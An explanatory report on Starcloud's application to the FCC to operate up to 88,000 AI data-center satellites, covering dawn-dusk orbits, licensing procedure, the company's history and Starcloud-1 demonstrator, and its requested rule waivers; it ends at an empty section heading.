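# Starcloud's application to the FCC for 88,000 data-center satellites

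## Orbital data centers and the FCC's part in licensing them

Starcloud, a start-up in Redmond, Washington, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, for permission to launch and operate up to 88,000 satellites that would together work as a data center for artificial intelligence (AI). The company dated its application 4 February 2026, and the FCC accepted it for filing on 13 March, as Advanced Television reported in *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Outside groups commented on the application in April, which some accounts give as the date of the request. The FCC had not yet decided on the application on 25 November 2026, when it approved a far larger system of the same kind from the rocket company SpaceX. That was the only such application the FCC had approved so far, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital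 Data Centers* (2026).

### What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries computer chips to run or train AI models and do other cloud computing. A data center on the ground uses electricity from the grid and, in many cases, water to cool its chips. Electricity is the main reason for moving the chips to orbit. The world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global electricity consumption, according to *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026). In its application, Starcloud (2026) argues that Western countries are not building power supplies fast enough to meet the demand from AI. A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection. It also needs no cooling water, but it has to radiate its heat away because there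 is no air in a vacuum to carry it off.

Suppose someone asks a question of an AI model running on a Starcloud satellite. The question travels over the internet to a ground station of a separate communications network, such as Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet constellation. The ground station sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite, which passes it by laser to the Starcloud satellite, through other Starlink satellites if necessary. Chips on the Starcloud satellite compute an answer, which returns by laser to the communications network and then by radio to the ground. The laser connections, called optical links, use no radio spectrum.

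With this design, Starcloud depends on other companies for every connection to its customers. It names Starlink, Amazon Leo, TeraWave (a network planned by the rocket company Blue Origin) and Kepler Communications as possible carriers, "subject to commercial arrangements". SpaceX, which owns Starlink, now has permission to build a competing data center.

In daily operation, Starcloud's satellites would not exchange signals directly with the ground. Each may carry a backup radio for use early in its life, at the end of its life and in emergencies. The radio would send down data on the satellite's condition, help operators locate it and receive their commands.

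### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most working satellites are. Starcloud wants to fly its satellites between 600 and 850 km, where each orbit takes 97 to 102 minutes. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the sustainable use of space, told the FCC in its comments (*SWF Filing*, 2026) that about 15,000 active satellites were in low Earth orbit in April 2026. Starlink, the largest constellation, had about 10,000 satellites, according to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*. Starcloud's full system of 88,000 satellites would be nearly six times the April total for the whole region.

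Most low orbits are poorly suited to machines that need steady power. A satellite at 600 km whose path runs through the middle of the Earth's shadow spends about 35 minutes of each orbit in the dark, running on batteries. Starcloud has chosen a dawn-dusk orbit to avoid this. Its satellites would follow the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. Seen from the Sun, this orbit forms a ring around the Earth, so the satellites do not pass behind the planet.

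The hoop has to keep facing the Sun while the Earth travels around it. If the plane of the orbit stayed fixed relative to the stars, it would stand edge-on to the Sun after three months. To keep pace, the plane has to turn eastward by 360 degrees a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. No engine has to do this, because the shape of the Earth does it. The Earth is slightly thicker at the equator than at the poles, and the extra mass pulls a satellite toward the plane of the equator. Since the satellite is moving, the pull does not flatten the orbit. It swings the orbit's plane slowly around the Earth's axis, much as a leaning top swings around instead of falling over. For a circular orbit the rate of this swing is

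dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

Here Ω is the direction in which the plane points, J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the Earth's bulge, R is the Earth's equatorial radius, a is the orbit's radius, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. At 600 km the formula gives −7.27 degrees a day multiplied by cos i. If the inclination is below 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and the plane drifts west, which is the wrong direction. An orbit over the poles, at 90 degrees, does not drift. Just above 90 degrees, the cosine is slightly negative and the plane drifts slowly east. The drift equals 0.986 degrees a day when cos i is about −0.136, at an inclination of 97.8 degrees. At 850 km, where the pull of the bulge is weaker, the inclination has to be 98.8 degrees. This is why the inclination of a sun-synchronous orbit, as engineers call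 it, is usually given as about 98 degrees.

A sun-synchronous orbit holds its angle to the Sun, but it gets near-constant sunlight only if it also follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator around dawn and dusk. An orbit that crosses at noon and midnight passes through the Earth's shadow on every circuit. Even a dawn-dusk orbit passes through shadow around one of the two solstices, when the Earth's axial tilt of 23.4 degrees adds to the orbit's lean of about 8 degrees away from the poles. At Starcloud's altitudes this season lasts two to three months a year, and the longest passage through shadow takes roughly 16 to 21 minutes per circuit. Starcloud's phrase "near-continuous power generation" is therefore fair, but the satellites will need batteries or will have to slow their computing for part of the year.

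### Why a radio regulator decides

US law divides the oversight of satellites among agencies by function. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries, all now under one set of rules called Part 450, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Moves to Single Licensing Framework for Commercial Space Launches*. The FCC licenses radio communications, so a US company needs its authorization to send signals to its satellites or receive signals from them. The agency assigns frequencies so that operators do not interfere with each other's signals, and it uses the same license to impose rules on debris. According to Viventine's guide *FCC Satellite Licensing*, every license binds the operator to its own plan for avoiding debris, which for low-orbit missions authorized since September 2024 includes removing each satellite from orbit within five years of the end of its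 mission.

Neither agency has general authority over what a satellite does between launch and reentry. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorize and continually supervise what their nationals do in space, and *Satellite Conference 2026* (SpaceNews, 2026) described a gap in US oversight of newer activities such as satellite servicing, debris removal and lunar missions. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce is trying to fill that gap. Executive Order 14335 directs the department to set up an authorization process for activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, and the Secure World Foundation thinks these could include orbital data centers.

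So far, the office has produced a voluntary certificate. Perry and Goel (2026), in *Ground Control to Major Reform*, describe a presumption of approval, with a decision within 120 days in most cases and 180 at the latest, and add that the certificate does not replace an FCC license. The office was collecting expressions of interest in a pilot until 5 October 2026, according to Hunton's *The Golden Age of Space Transportation Is Here*. The certificate comes too late to have much effect on Starcloud's application.

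The FCC decides on Starcloud's 88,000 satellites only because they would have a backup radio link for control. Their optical links need no radio license. For the backup link, Starcloud wants to use 18.8 to 19.3 GHz toward the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz toward the satellites. Both ranges are in the Ka-band, a set of high frequencies widely used for satellite internet. Starcloud asks to use them on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", which means that it may not disturb other users of the band and has no claim against them if they disturb its signals.

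Interference is the issue the FCC knows best, and it is probably the easiest one in this application. Outside groups mostly object to crowded orbits, satellites burning up and effects on the night sky. The Secure World Foundation argues that rules written for spectrum may not deal adequately with physical congestion, especially when a system relies on lasers, but concedes that several of its concerns may lie outside the FCC's authority. According to Smith, the FCC held in its November ruling on SpaceX that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

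### From filing to decision

Acceptance for filing is an early and modest step. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) of 20 March, one of its regular notices, lists applications that staff have found acceptable "upon initial review". The agency reserves the right to return any of them if further review shows that they break its rules, and warns that its treatment of one application may depend on its action on another ahead in the queue. When the FCC accepted Starcloud's application on 13 March, it therefore found the papers complete enough for public comment, without judging whether the system was safe, useful or likely to work.

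Starcloud filed under a body of rules called Part 25. Under those rules, as Viventine sets them out, an application for satellites outside geostationary orbit goes through these steps:

1. The company files a form about itself, a schedule of its orbits and frequencies, and technical exhibits that include an interference analysis and a debris plan. The fee is $34,350.
2. FCC staff check within 60 days whether the application is complete. Starcloud waited 37 days for this and SpaceX five.
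3. The FCC publishes a notice, and anyone may comment or petition against the application for 30 days. The applicant then responds and the objectors reply. In SpaceX's case the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allowed ten days for responses and another seven for replies.
4. If several companies want the same band, the FCC can open a processing round. It considers together all the applications that arrive before a cut-off date, and those it grants have equal rights to the band. Systems from later rounds rank behind them.
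5. Staff review the engineering and any coordination with other users of the band, including federal agencies.
6. The FCC grants the application, usually with conditions, or grants part of it and defers the rest, or turns it down.

A company that wins a license must post a surety bond within 30 days and forfeits the money if it builds too slowly. The bond grows from $1 million to at most $5 million. Half of the satellites must be operating within six years and all of them within nine, so Starcloud would need 44,000 in operation within six years. Starcloud has asked the FCC to waive the bond, these deployment milestones and the processing round.

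The April dates follow from the 30-day comment period, which, counted from 13 March, ended on Sunday 12 April. The Secure World Foundation filed on Friday 10 April, and the comments that the American Astronomical Society later posted on its website (AAS 2026) are dated Monday 13 April. The date in an FCC file number can be earlier than the filing date. SpaceX's number contains the date 8 January, but SpaceX filed on 30 January. The 2 February date in the number for Starcloud's application, SAT-LOA-20260202-00073, may therefore not be the date Starcloud filed.

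By 25 November Starcloud had waited almost ten months for a decision, which is no sign of trouble. Logos Space Services, another satellite company, filed on 30 October 2024 and waited fifteen months, until 30 January 2026. The FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026) lists its application as granted in part and deferred in part. Partial grants are common for large systems. Viventine recounts that when SpaceX asked for 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites, the FCC first allowed 7,500.

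With Starcloud's application still pending, the FCC (2026) announced on 22 July 2026 that it was replacing Part 25 with a new Part 100, which it calls a "licensing assembly line". The agency will now presume that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)* gives the new timetable: 30 days for the completeness check, 15 for comments, ten for responses and five for replies. The FCC then has 60 days after the comment period to tell a satellite applicant about any remaining obstacles. It will still review waiver requests individually, but companies will need fewer waivers because processing rounds become voluntary and only companies that join one must post a bond, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026).

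Starcloud applied too early to count on any of this. According to Perry and Goel, applications that are pending when Part 100 takes effect will "generally" continue under the rules in place when they were filed. The FCC does seem willing to make exceptions. It gave SpaceX, which had also applied under Part 25, seven years to launch its first satellite, nine for a tenth of the system, twelve for half and fourteen for the whole. DLA Piper lists the same intervals for systems outside a processing round under Part 100.

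## 2024 and 2025: from a start-up's proposal to one satellite in orbit

Starcloud began as Lumen Orbit, a start-up that wanted to process data for other companies' satellites. Its three founders started it in December 2023 and announced it in March 2024, according to Payload's *Lumen Orbit Raises $2.4M to Speed Up Downlink*. Philip Johnston, the chief executive, had worked on projects for national space agencies at the consultancy McKinsey. Ezra Feilden, the chief technology officer, had designed satellites for a decade and specialized in solar arrays and other structures that unfold in orbit. Adi Oltean, the chief engineer, came from SpaceX's Starlink network team and had earlier run large language models on clusters of chips at Microsoft. Starcloud gives these backgrounds in a post for Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

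The founders' first plan addressed a bottleneck they knew from their earlier jobs. A satellite that photographs the Earth can usually send its pictures down only while passing over a ground station. Feilden told Payload about waiting two or three hours for a pass, then receiving a few hundred kilobytes. Lumen Orbit would fly about 300 satellites at 315 km, below its customers' satellites, to collect the customers' raw data, run AI models on it and send down only the findings. The company told GeekWire, a technology news site, that a 60 kg demonstrator would fly in May 2025 and a full-scale prototype at the end of that year.

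By September 2024 the founders had a much larger plan, to train AI models in orbit for customers on the ground. Johnston told Bisnow for its article *Startup Says Space Data Centers Are The Answer To AI Power Crunch* that an expected fall in launch prices had prompted the change. The founders kept the satellite-data business as a source of early income. In February 2025 they renamed the company Starcloud because Lumen Technologies held trademark rights to "Lumen" for data centers, Stankova reported in *Lumen Orbit Rebrands to Starcloud with Starcloud.com*.

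### The five-gigawatt station

The founders set out the new plan in a white paper, *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024). They proposed a single station in a dawn-dusk orbit with five gigawatts of power, about 50 times as much as a large data center of the time. Its solar array would measure roughly 4 km by 4 km. The cells they chose turn 22 percent of sunlight into electricity and would cover 90 percent of the surface, so an array exactly 4 km on each side would produce 4.3 gigawatts. Five gigawatts would need sides of 4.3 km.

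The chips would travel in containers of up to 100 tons, each filling a rocket. A container would hold about 300 racks, the cabinets that house servers, and draw around 40 megawatts. It would dock with a central spine through one port that supplied electricity, coolant and data connections. Rockets would deliver additional and replacement containers and panels, so the station could grow gradually and keep up with new chips. The containers would have to sit within a few hundred meters of each other, because chips that train a large model together exchange results constantly, and longer distances would delay them.

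Getting rid of the heat would take radiators almost half the size of the solar array. In the first version of the white paper, Feilden and colleagues called this system "the most significant technical challenge" for very large data centers in space. After the company changed its name, they issued a version that left out this sentence and added a calculation of how much heat a radiator at 20°C would give off.

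Their case for the station rests on a comparison of two 40-megawatt data centers, one on the ground and one in orbit, over ten years:

| Item | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million | $2 million, for the solar array |
| Launch | none | $5 million |
| Cooling | $7 million | no figure |
| Backup power | $20 million | none |
| Radiation shielding | none | $1.2 million |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

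On the ground, supplying 40 megawatts continuously for ten years takes about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $140 million at 4 cents each. In orbit, the energy is free once the array is in place, and Feilden and colleagues put its effective price at about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The table covers only part of each data center's cost. The paper assumes that a satellite's structure would cost about as much as a building and that all remaining hardware, including the chips, would cost the same in both places, so the table leaves these items out. It also omits the cost of the radiators and of assembling the station. It counts a single launch for the chips, solar panels and radiators together, although elsewhere in the paper one launch carries only the chips, and the panels and radiators need about one more. A second launch would raise the orbital total to $13.2 million, still less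 than a tenth of the ground figure.

Whether orbit is cheaper therefore depends on the launch price. The founders assumed $5 million to launch 100 tons, which they gave as about $30 per kilogram, though it works out to $50. No rocket came close to this price in 2024, but the founders expected it "long term" from large reusable rockets such as SpaceX's Starship. Bisnow reported that the company was to pay SpaceX more than $6,500 per kilogram to launch its first two prototypes. At that rate, launching 100 tons would cost $650 million, almost four times the ground total. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because launching a small satellite on a shared flight costs more per kilogram than filling a rocket. But if two launches are needed and the other assumptions hold, orbit becomes cheaper than the ground only when the launch price is below roughly $700 to $800 per kilogram. The team behind Google's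 own orbital project, Suncatcher, estimates that launch prices have to fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035, according to Scientific American.

### Early criticism and the company's replies

Critics responded within weeks. Scott Manley, who has a popular YouTube channel on spaceflight, expected higher costs for cooling, connections, mass production and reaching the chosen orbit. Manley thought the company might solve these problems but doubted that the final numbers would be "anywhere near as good as this". Rick Ward, chief executive of OrbitsEdge, another space data center start-up, accepted much of the engineering but objected to the business case. Ward told Bisnow that a data center makes sense if it pays for itself in three to five years, but not if it takes 99. Ward also suspected the founders of jumping on the AI bandwagon.

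Johnston replied that data centers in space are "a complete inevitability below a certain launch-cost threshold". He thereby conceded the critics' main point, since the argument then depends on when launches will become that cheap, which Starcloud does not control.

angadh's *Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre* later tested the claim that a 40-megawatt data center would fit into one launch. It estimated the mass of the solar arrays from those on the International Space Station and concluded that they would fill four launches. The radiators would fill another four, and the whole data center up to 22. At the founders' price of $5 million each, 22 launches would cost $110 million and bring the orbital total to about $113 million. That would still be a third less than the cost of a data center on the ground, but a modest rise in the launch price would eliminate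 the difference.

The analysis set off a long discussion on the forum Hacker News. One commenter, who works on space robots, thought that even 22 launches might be too few, because the estimate left out repair equipment. Operators on the ground replace broken parts all the time, but in orbit this would take robots that could reach every server and repair each other. Another commenter, who had run data centers, answered that operators often leave dead servers in place. Starcloud could do the same, this commenter argued, if it tested its hardware rigorously before launch, carried spares and replaced a whole unit once enough of it had failed. The commenter also pointed out that the analysis assumed ordinary Nvidia racks, which Starcloud would probably lighten.

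In the white paper, Feilden and colleagues cite Project Natick as evidence on reliability. Microsoft ran servers in a sealed container on the seabed for years and lost six of 855, against eight of 135 in a parallel test on land, according to figures quoted in the forum discussion. The result supports the idea of leaving servers unattended in a sealed container, but a server in orbit would lack the cooling and radiation shielding that seawater provides.

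Before the first launch, Johnston said that an orbital data center would save ten times its carbon dioxide emissions over its life, according to NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*. But Futurism reported that researchers at Saarland University in Germany had calculated that computing in orbit could cause up to ten times more emissions than computing on the ground, mostly because of launch and reentry. The estimates differ partly because Starcloud compared its design with a data center that runs on natural gas, which emits more than one with a cleaner power supply.

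### Starcloud-1

The company's demonstrator, by then called Starcloud-1, reached orbit on 2 November 2025, about six months later than planned. It weighed 60 kg, was about the size of a small fridge and carried one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centers. It shared a Falcon 9 rocket with other customers' satellites on a SpaceX flight named Bandwagon-4. Starcloud wanted to learn whether an ordinary data-center chip could work reliably in the radiation of space.

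In December the company announced that the chip had run an already trained language model from Google, which produced the greeting "Greetings, Earthlings!" and some remarks about the Earth. The chip had also trained a small model from scratch on the complete works of Shakespeare, using nanoGPT, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model's English was shaky. GeekWire quotes the sentence "They can it like you from me speak." Starcloud describes the training run as the first time a spacecraft trained a large language model, but "large" is a stretch, since Shakespeare's works contain less than a million words and commercial models are trained on trillions.

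The satellite ran a Gemma model, one of a family of smaller Google models that anyone can download. Starcloud calls it "a version of Gemini", the name of Google's main commercial models, on its mission page, but the same page quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Nvidia had said in advance that Starcloud would fly Gemma, and the model's published reply identified it as Gemma.

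Starcloud does not say on its mission page how long the chip ran, how much power it drew or how often radiation caused errors. Johnston told GeekWire that the chip would begin analyzing radar images from Capella Space, a satellite company, in 2026. That would have been a more demanding test, but the page lists only the Gemma and nanoGPT runs.

A year after launch, the satellite was still in orbit and transmitting. Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, the record of a network of amateur receiving stations, shows radio signals from it up to 7 November 2026. The satellite had dropped about 14 km from its starting orbit, to an altitude of roughly 500 km. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, from another amateur network, lists it as operational, with orbital data from 26 November. The signals come from the satellite's radio, so they do not show whether the H100 still works. Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1* estimates that the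 satellite will burn up in the atmosphere within one to three years.

The mission showed that an H100 can survive a launch and then run and train AI models in orbit. This was worth testing because satellite builders have usually relied on slower chips designed to resist radiation. But one chip is too small a sample for a useful estimate of the failure rate. Even if it has worked for the whole year, that result rules out only failure rates above 95 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5 percent of chips fail each year, Starcloud would have to run 59 of them for a year without losing any. Feilden and colleagues themselves wrote that the effects of aging "must be thoroughly evaluated through multiple in-orbit demonstrations" before the company scaled up.

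The conditions were also easier in some ways than those Starcloud now plans for. An H100 gives off at most about 700 watts of heat, and the company's later satellites would have to shed nearly 300 times as much. Chips would receive more radiation on a near-polar orbit at 600 to 850 km than they do on Starcloud-1, which orbits at 500 km and stays within about 45 degrees of the equator. Starcloud-1's orbit is harder in one respect, because it passes through shadow on most circuits, unlike that of a dawn-dusk satellite. Because Starcloud-1 flew alone, it could not test how thousands of satellites would share work or avoid each other.

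### From one station to many satellites

Shortly before the launch of Starcloud-1, Nvidia was still describing Starcloud's goal as a five-gigawatt station 4 km across. In December 2025, Johnston instead told GeekWire about a plan for tens of thousands of separate satellites that would follow each other around the Earth and pass data from one to the next by laser. The company would work toward this through a series of numbered designs.

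Starcloud-2 would generate about 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1. It would carry several H100s, Nvidia's newer B200 chip and equipment from a large cloud company that Johnston did not name. Johnston expected to launch it in October 2026, but SiliconANGLE later gave the date as 2027. The satellite is meant to do paid work, including analyzing other satellites' data, which the founders had in mind in early 2024.

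Starcloud-3 is the design for mass production. In December 2025, Johnston described it as a two-ton satellite with 100 kilowatts of power, shaped so that Starship could release many of them one after another. SiliconANGLE later reported 200 kilowatts. At 200 kilowatts each, 25,000 satellites would match the power of the five-gigawatt station. Starcloud-4 is to follow.

Splitting the station into separate satellites removes some of its hardest problems. Starcloud no longer has to join 100-ton modules in orbit or unfold an array the size of a small town. A factory can mass-produce one design, and the company can start selling computing time with the first few satellites. A fault that might have shut down much of the station would disable only one satellite, which Starcloud can replace without sending a repair robot. One of the Hacker News commenters had recommended a similar design, a swarm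 of cheap, simple satellites linked by radio.

The change adds weight. At two tons per 100 kilowatts, 40 megawatts would take 400 satellites weighing 800 tons in all, or eight launches of 100 tons each. The white paper allowed for about two launches. The newer figure is closer to what a buildable satellite might weigh, and it makes the company depend even more on cheap launches.

It also affects what work the system can do well. A signal crosses the few hundred meters between the station's containers in about a microsecond. It takes about 74 milliseconds, tens of thousands of times longer, to reach the far side of a ring of satellites 700 km up. Such a system is suited to answering users' questions, because each satellite can handle a request by itself. Training a very large model, the purpose in the white paper's title, would be much harder unless the satellites doing it flew close together.

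Starcloud changed its business along with its design. Johnston now compared the company, which had 12 employees, to an energy provider. It would provide the satellite, including its power, cooling and data connection, and customers would install and pay for their own chips, which cost far more than the satellite. Johnston said that Crusoe, a cloud company, had agreed to take ten gigawatts for five years from 2032 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, in a deal worth $13.1 billion. That price is below the white paper's assumed 4 cents for electricity on the ground, but 15 times its forecast cost of energy in orbit.

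Johnston also told GeekWire that the company had begun seeking an FCC license for the Starcloud-3 satellites. Two months later, the company filed its application for 88,000 satellites.

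## February 2026: what the application says and which rules it asks to waive

Starcloud's application includes a five-page narrative, signed by Feilden, that describes the system and argues for it. A standard FCC form called Schedule S lists orbits, frequencies and antennas. A technical attachment and a debris report cover the engineering, and Starcloud asks the FCC to waive some of its rules in a separate paper. The narrative, the form and the waiver requests describe the backup radio in more detail than the data center.

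### The narrative

In the narrative, Starcloud asks to operate up to 88,000 satellites that would be alike in size, mass, maneuverability and communications. Only their computing hardware might differ, which fits Johnston's plan to let customers install their own chips. The satellites would cross the equator at about 06:00 local time and fly between 600 and 850 km, in orbital shells, or bands of altitude, up to 50 km thick. Five shells of the full thickness would fill that range. Starcloud chose the range as a compromise, because higher satellites meet less air and spend more time in sunlight but receive more radiation and are harder for rockets to reach. Within the range, Starcloud prefers "lightly used" altitudes, but it doesn't say which ones or how many shells it would fill.

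Customers' data would travel by laser through other companies' networks, so Starcloud asks the FCC to license only one radio link, a Ka-band backup for controlling the satellites.

Starcloud spends much of the narrative arguing that AI needs such a system. It calls orbital data centers "the only truly scalable way" to meet AI's demand for electricity and predicts that they will be the most cost-effective source of computing "this decade". It expects reusable rockets such as Starship to carry millions of tons to orbit each year, and says computing in space "could surpass global electricity consumption".

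The 88,000 satellites would use far less electricity than the world does. If each had the 200 kilowatts that SiliconANGLE reported for Starcloud-3, the whole system would have 17.6 gigawatts. Running all year, it would use about 154 terawatt-hours, more than a third of what the world's data centers used in 2024 but only about 0.6 percent of global electricity consumption. Matching global consumption would take some 16 million such satellites. The claim about cost is hard to check because the narrative contains no prices. In their 2024 white paper, the founders expected launch prices to fall to the level they needed only in the "long term".

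### A form that lists two satellites

*Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), the Schedule S form that Starcloud filed, lists two satellites that will operate at the same time. One is at 600 km and the other at 850 km, each in its own orbital plane, the flat surface in which a satellite circles the Earth. Both have an expected working life of five years.

The two satellites represent the lowest and highest orbits in the system. Starcloud's *Waiver Requests* explains that listing every combination of orbit and antenna would produce an unmanageable amount of data, so the company gives these two cases instead. It also says that the form's software would not accept the system's 5 MHz-wide radio channels. Starcloud asks the FCC to waive the form's format requirements where its system does not fit them.

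Two limiting cases are a reasonable shortcut for judging interference from a single satellite. A signal spreads out as it travels, so the same transmitter's signal is twice as strong on the ground directly below when sent from 600 km as from 850 km. If the lower satellite causes no trouble, a higher one should not either. But the shortcut does not show how the signals of many satellites would add up, or how closely the satellites would fly. Starcloud's explanation also accounts for only some of the missing information. A long list of antenna settings might well be unmanageable, but the total number of satellites needs only one box on the form.

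Some of the other entries look like placeholders. The form gives the direction of both orbital planes as zero degrees on 1 April 2024. A satellite in such a plane would have crossed the equator shortly after 11 a.m. local time, and the stated tolerance of 30 degrees would shift this by only two hours either way. Satellites in that orbit would pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit, which Starcloud wants to avoid, so it probably intends the 06:00 crossing given in the narrative. The form also allows the altitudes to vary by 100 km either way. Read literally, this would let satellites fly at 500 to 700 km and 750 to 950 km, partly outside the range in the narrative.

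The form gives more detail about the backup radio. The satellite's antenna would concentrate its signal 10,000-fold into a steerable beam. A beam that narrow is about 2 degrees wide and, from 600 km, covers a spot roughly 20 km across. The transmitter would need to feed less than a tenth of a watt into the antenna to reach the maximum signal strength Starcloud lists. These figures support the company's claim that one satellite would disturb few other users.

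### What the documents leave out

Starcloud gives no mass, size or power for its satellites in the narrative, the form or the waiver requests. The American Astronomical Society (2026), which represents professional astronomers in the United States, complains in its comments that the satellites are of "unspecified but presumably very large size". Starcloud partly confirms this in its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, which says the satellites "necessarily have a large surface area for their size".

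Most of the questions that outside groups have raised depend on these numbers. A satellite's power determines how much sunlight it must collect and how much heat it must shed, and so how large its panels must be. Larger panels reflect more light toward telescopes and are more likely to be hit by debris. The satellite's mass determines how many rockets Starcloud needs and how much material burns up in the atmosphere. Johnston said in December 2025 that a Starcloud-3 satellite would weigh two tons, so 88,000 of them would total 176,000 tons. But Starcloud did not include that weight in its narrative, and the design's reported power has since doubled.

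Starcloud also does not say in the narrative how it would arrange the satellites within its shells. If all 88,000 were in a single ring at 725 km, they would be about 500 meters apart. Starcloud will have to spread them over different altitudes and orbital planes, and the collision risk depends on how it does so.

In the technical attachment, as quoted by the American Astronomical Society, Starcloud says its system is "not economically viable at scale" without the steady sunlight of an orbit with a 06:00 crossing. This leaves little room for a compromise in which the FCC moves the satellites to another kind of orbit.

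### $13.1 billion in letters of interest

Starcloud tells the FCC that its plans are "not speculative promises". As evidence, it says it has raised "substantial funding", without giving the amount, and launched Starcloud-1 less than two years after its founding. It also says it has "$13.1B of letters of interest from hyperscale cloud operators". "Hyperscale" usually refers to the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The waiver requests do not name the operators or give quantities, prices or delivery dates.

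A letter of interest is a statement that a company may want to buy something if it becomes available on suitable terms. It does not normally oblige the company to buy or pay anything. An order commits the buyer to a quantity and a price, and usually gives the seller a claim if the buyer backs out. Signing a letter of interest costs a cloud company almost nothing and may be useful if orbital computing turns out to be cheap. The letters show that potential customers take the idea seriously enough to sign, but not that anyone will pay $13.1 billion.

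Johnston said Crusoe had agreed to a deal for the same amount, ten gigawatts from 2032, so the letters in the application probably refer largely or entirely to that deal. If so, Starcloud described it more cautiously to the regulator than Johnston did to the press. Crusoe is also much smaller than the companies usually called hyperscale.

To supply Crusoe with ten gigawatts in 2032 under the deal, Starcloud would need 50,000 satellites in orbit at 200 kilowatts each. At 100 kilowatts each, it would need 100,000, more than it has applied for. Under the FCC's rules at the time of filing, a license granted at the end of 2026 would require 44,000 satellites by the end of 2032. If Starcloud expects to serve Crusoe on schedule, it should also expect to meet this deadline, but it is asking the FCC to remove it.

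### What the rules are for

The FCC may waive a rule for good cause, including when a waiver would serve the public interest or the agency's own policy better than strict application of the rule. Starcloud's argument therefore depends on why the rules exist.

In a processing round, the FCC considers competing satellite applications together. It introduced these rounds more than two decades ago because it feared that the first low-orbit system in a band would keep all others out, according to its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that created the new Part 100. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a dish on the ground can point at it and largely ignore its neighbors. Low-orbit satellites cross the whole sky, and one company's satellites regularly pass in front of another's.

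In recent rounds, competitors had 90 days to file their own applications. Systems in the same round divide the band when they would otherwise interfere and cannot agree on another solution. A company in a later round must either reach an agreement with the earlier ones or show that its system will reduce an earlier system's data throughput by no more than 3 percent and change the share of time that system is available by no more than 0.4 percent. After ten years, the earlier systems lose this protection and share the band equally with the later ones.

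The FCC sets deployment milestones to prevent what it calls warehousing, in which a company holds rights it has no serious intention or ability to use and so keeps them from others. Under Part 25, a low-orbit operator that does not have half its satellites working within six years can keep only those already in orbit.

The surety bond adds a financial penalty. A surety company guarantees a payment to the US Treasury if the licensee gives up its license before meeting the deadline or misses it. The amount A grows with the number of days D since the FCC granted the license:

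A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D/2192

The bond starts at $1 million, reaches $3 million after three years and stops growing at $5 million after six years (2,192 days). The obligation ends once half the satellites are working, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026).

The $5 million bond comes to $57 per satellite for a system of 88,000. Starcloud's founders assumed they would pay $5 million for a single launch. The amount is negligible for a company that can afford to build this system, and posting the bond is little evidence that the company can afford the rest.

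### Starcloud's argument for the waivers

Starcloud asks the FCC to waive the processing round, the milestones and the bond on essentially the same grounds:

1. The satellites will communicate almost entirely by laser and use radio only as a backup.
2. Starcloud accepts that its radio may not disturb other users of the band and has no protection from them. It also claims no priority over companies that arrive later.
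3. Starcloud therefore cannot keep anyone, now or in the future, from using the band.
4. The processing round, the milestones and the bond exist to stop companies from keeping others out.
5. Applying them to Starcloud would cost it time and money without benefiting anyone.

Starcloud's argument for waiving the processing round is strong as far as radio is concerned. It cites four precedents, including a 2016 decision in which the FCC waived the round for the satellite-phone company Iridium because its system would leave room for others. In July 2026, the FCC wrote that it had regularly waived processing rounds in recent years instead of opening new ones. In several of those cases, including Logos's, it required the company to coordinate with all existing and future users of the band and to follow the sharing rules of any later round. It could easily attach the same conditions to a license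 for Starcloud.

The claim that Starcloud will use very little spectrum is plausible, but the company gives no estimate of how often the backup radios would transmit. Even if each satellite rarely used its radio, at least one of the 88,000 could be transmitting at any given time. Because the satellites have a working life of five years, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 a year, or about 48 a day. If each satellite used its backup radio for a month after launch and another month at the end of its life, nearly 3,000 satellites would be relying on the radio at any given time. With narrow beams and 5 MHz channels, this may still cause no harmful interference, but Starcloud has not provided a calculation to show that.

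Giving up protection is also risky for Starcloud, because the backup radio is for emergencies, when the laser link has failed or a satellite is out of control. If another operator's signal then drowns out Starcloud's commands, Starcloud has no right to make that operator stop. According to the FCC, SpaceX asked for nearly the same frequencies, on the same terms, for its own orbital data centers. Neither company could require the other to stop interfering. Starcloud argues, correctly, that an unprotected backup link is safer than none, but the link would be least dependable in a crowded band.

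### Room in orbit

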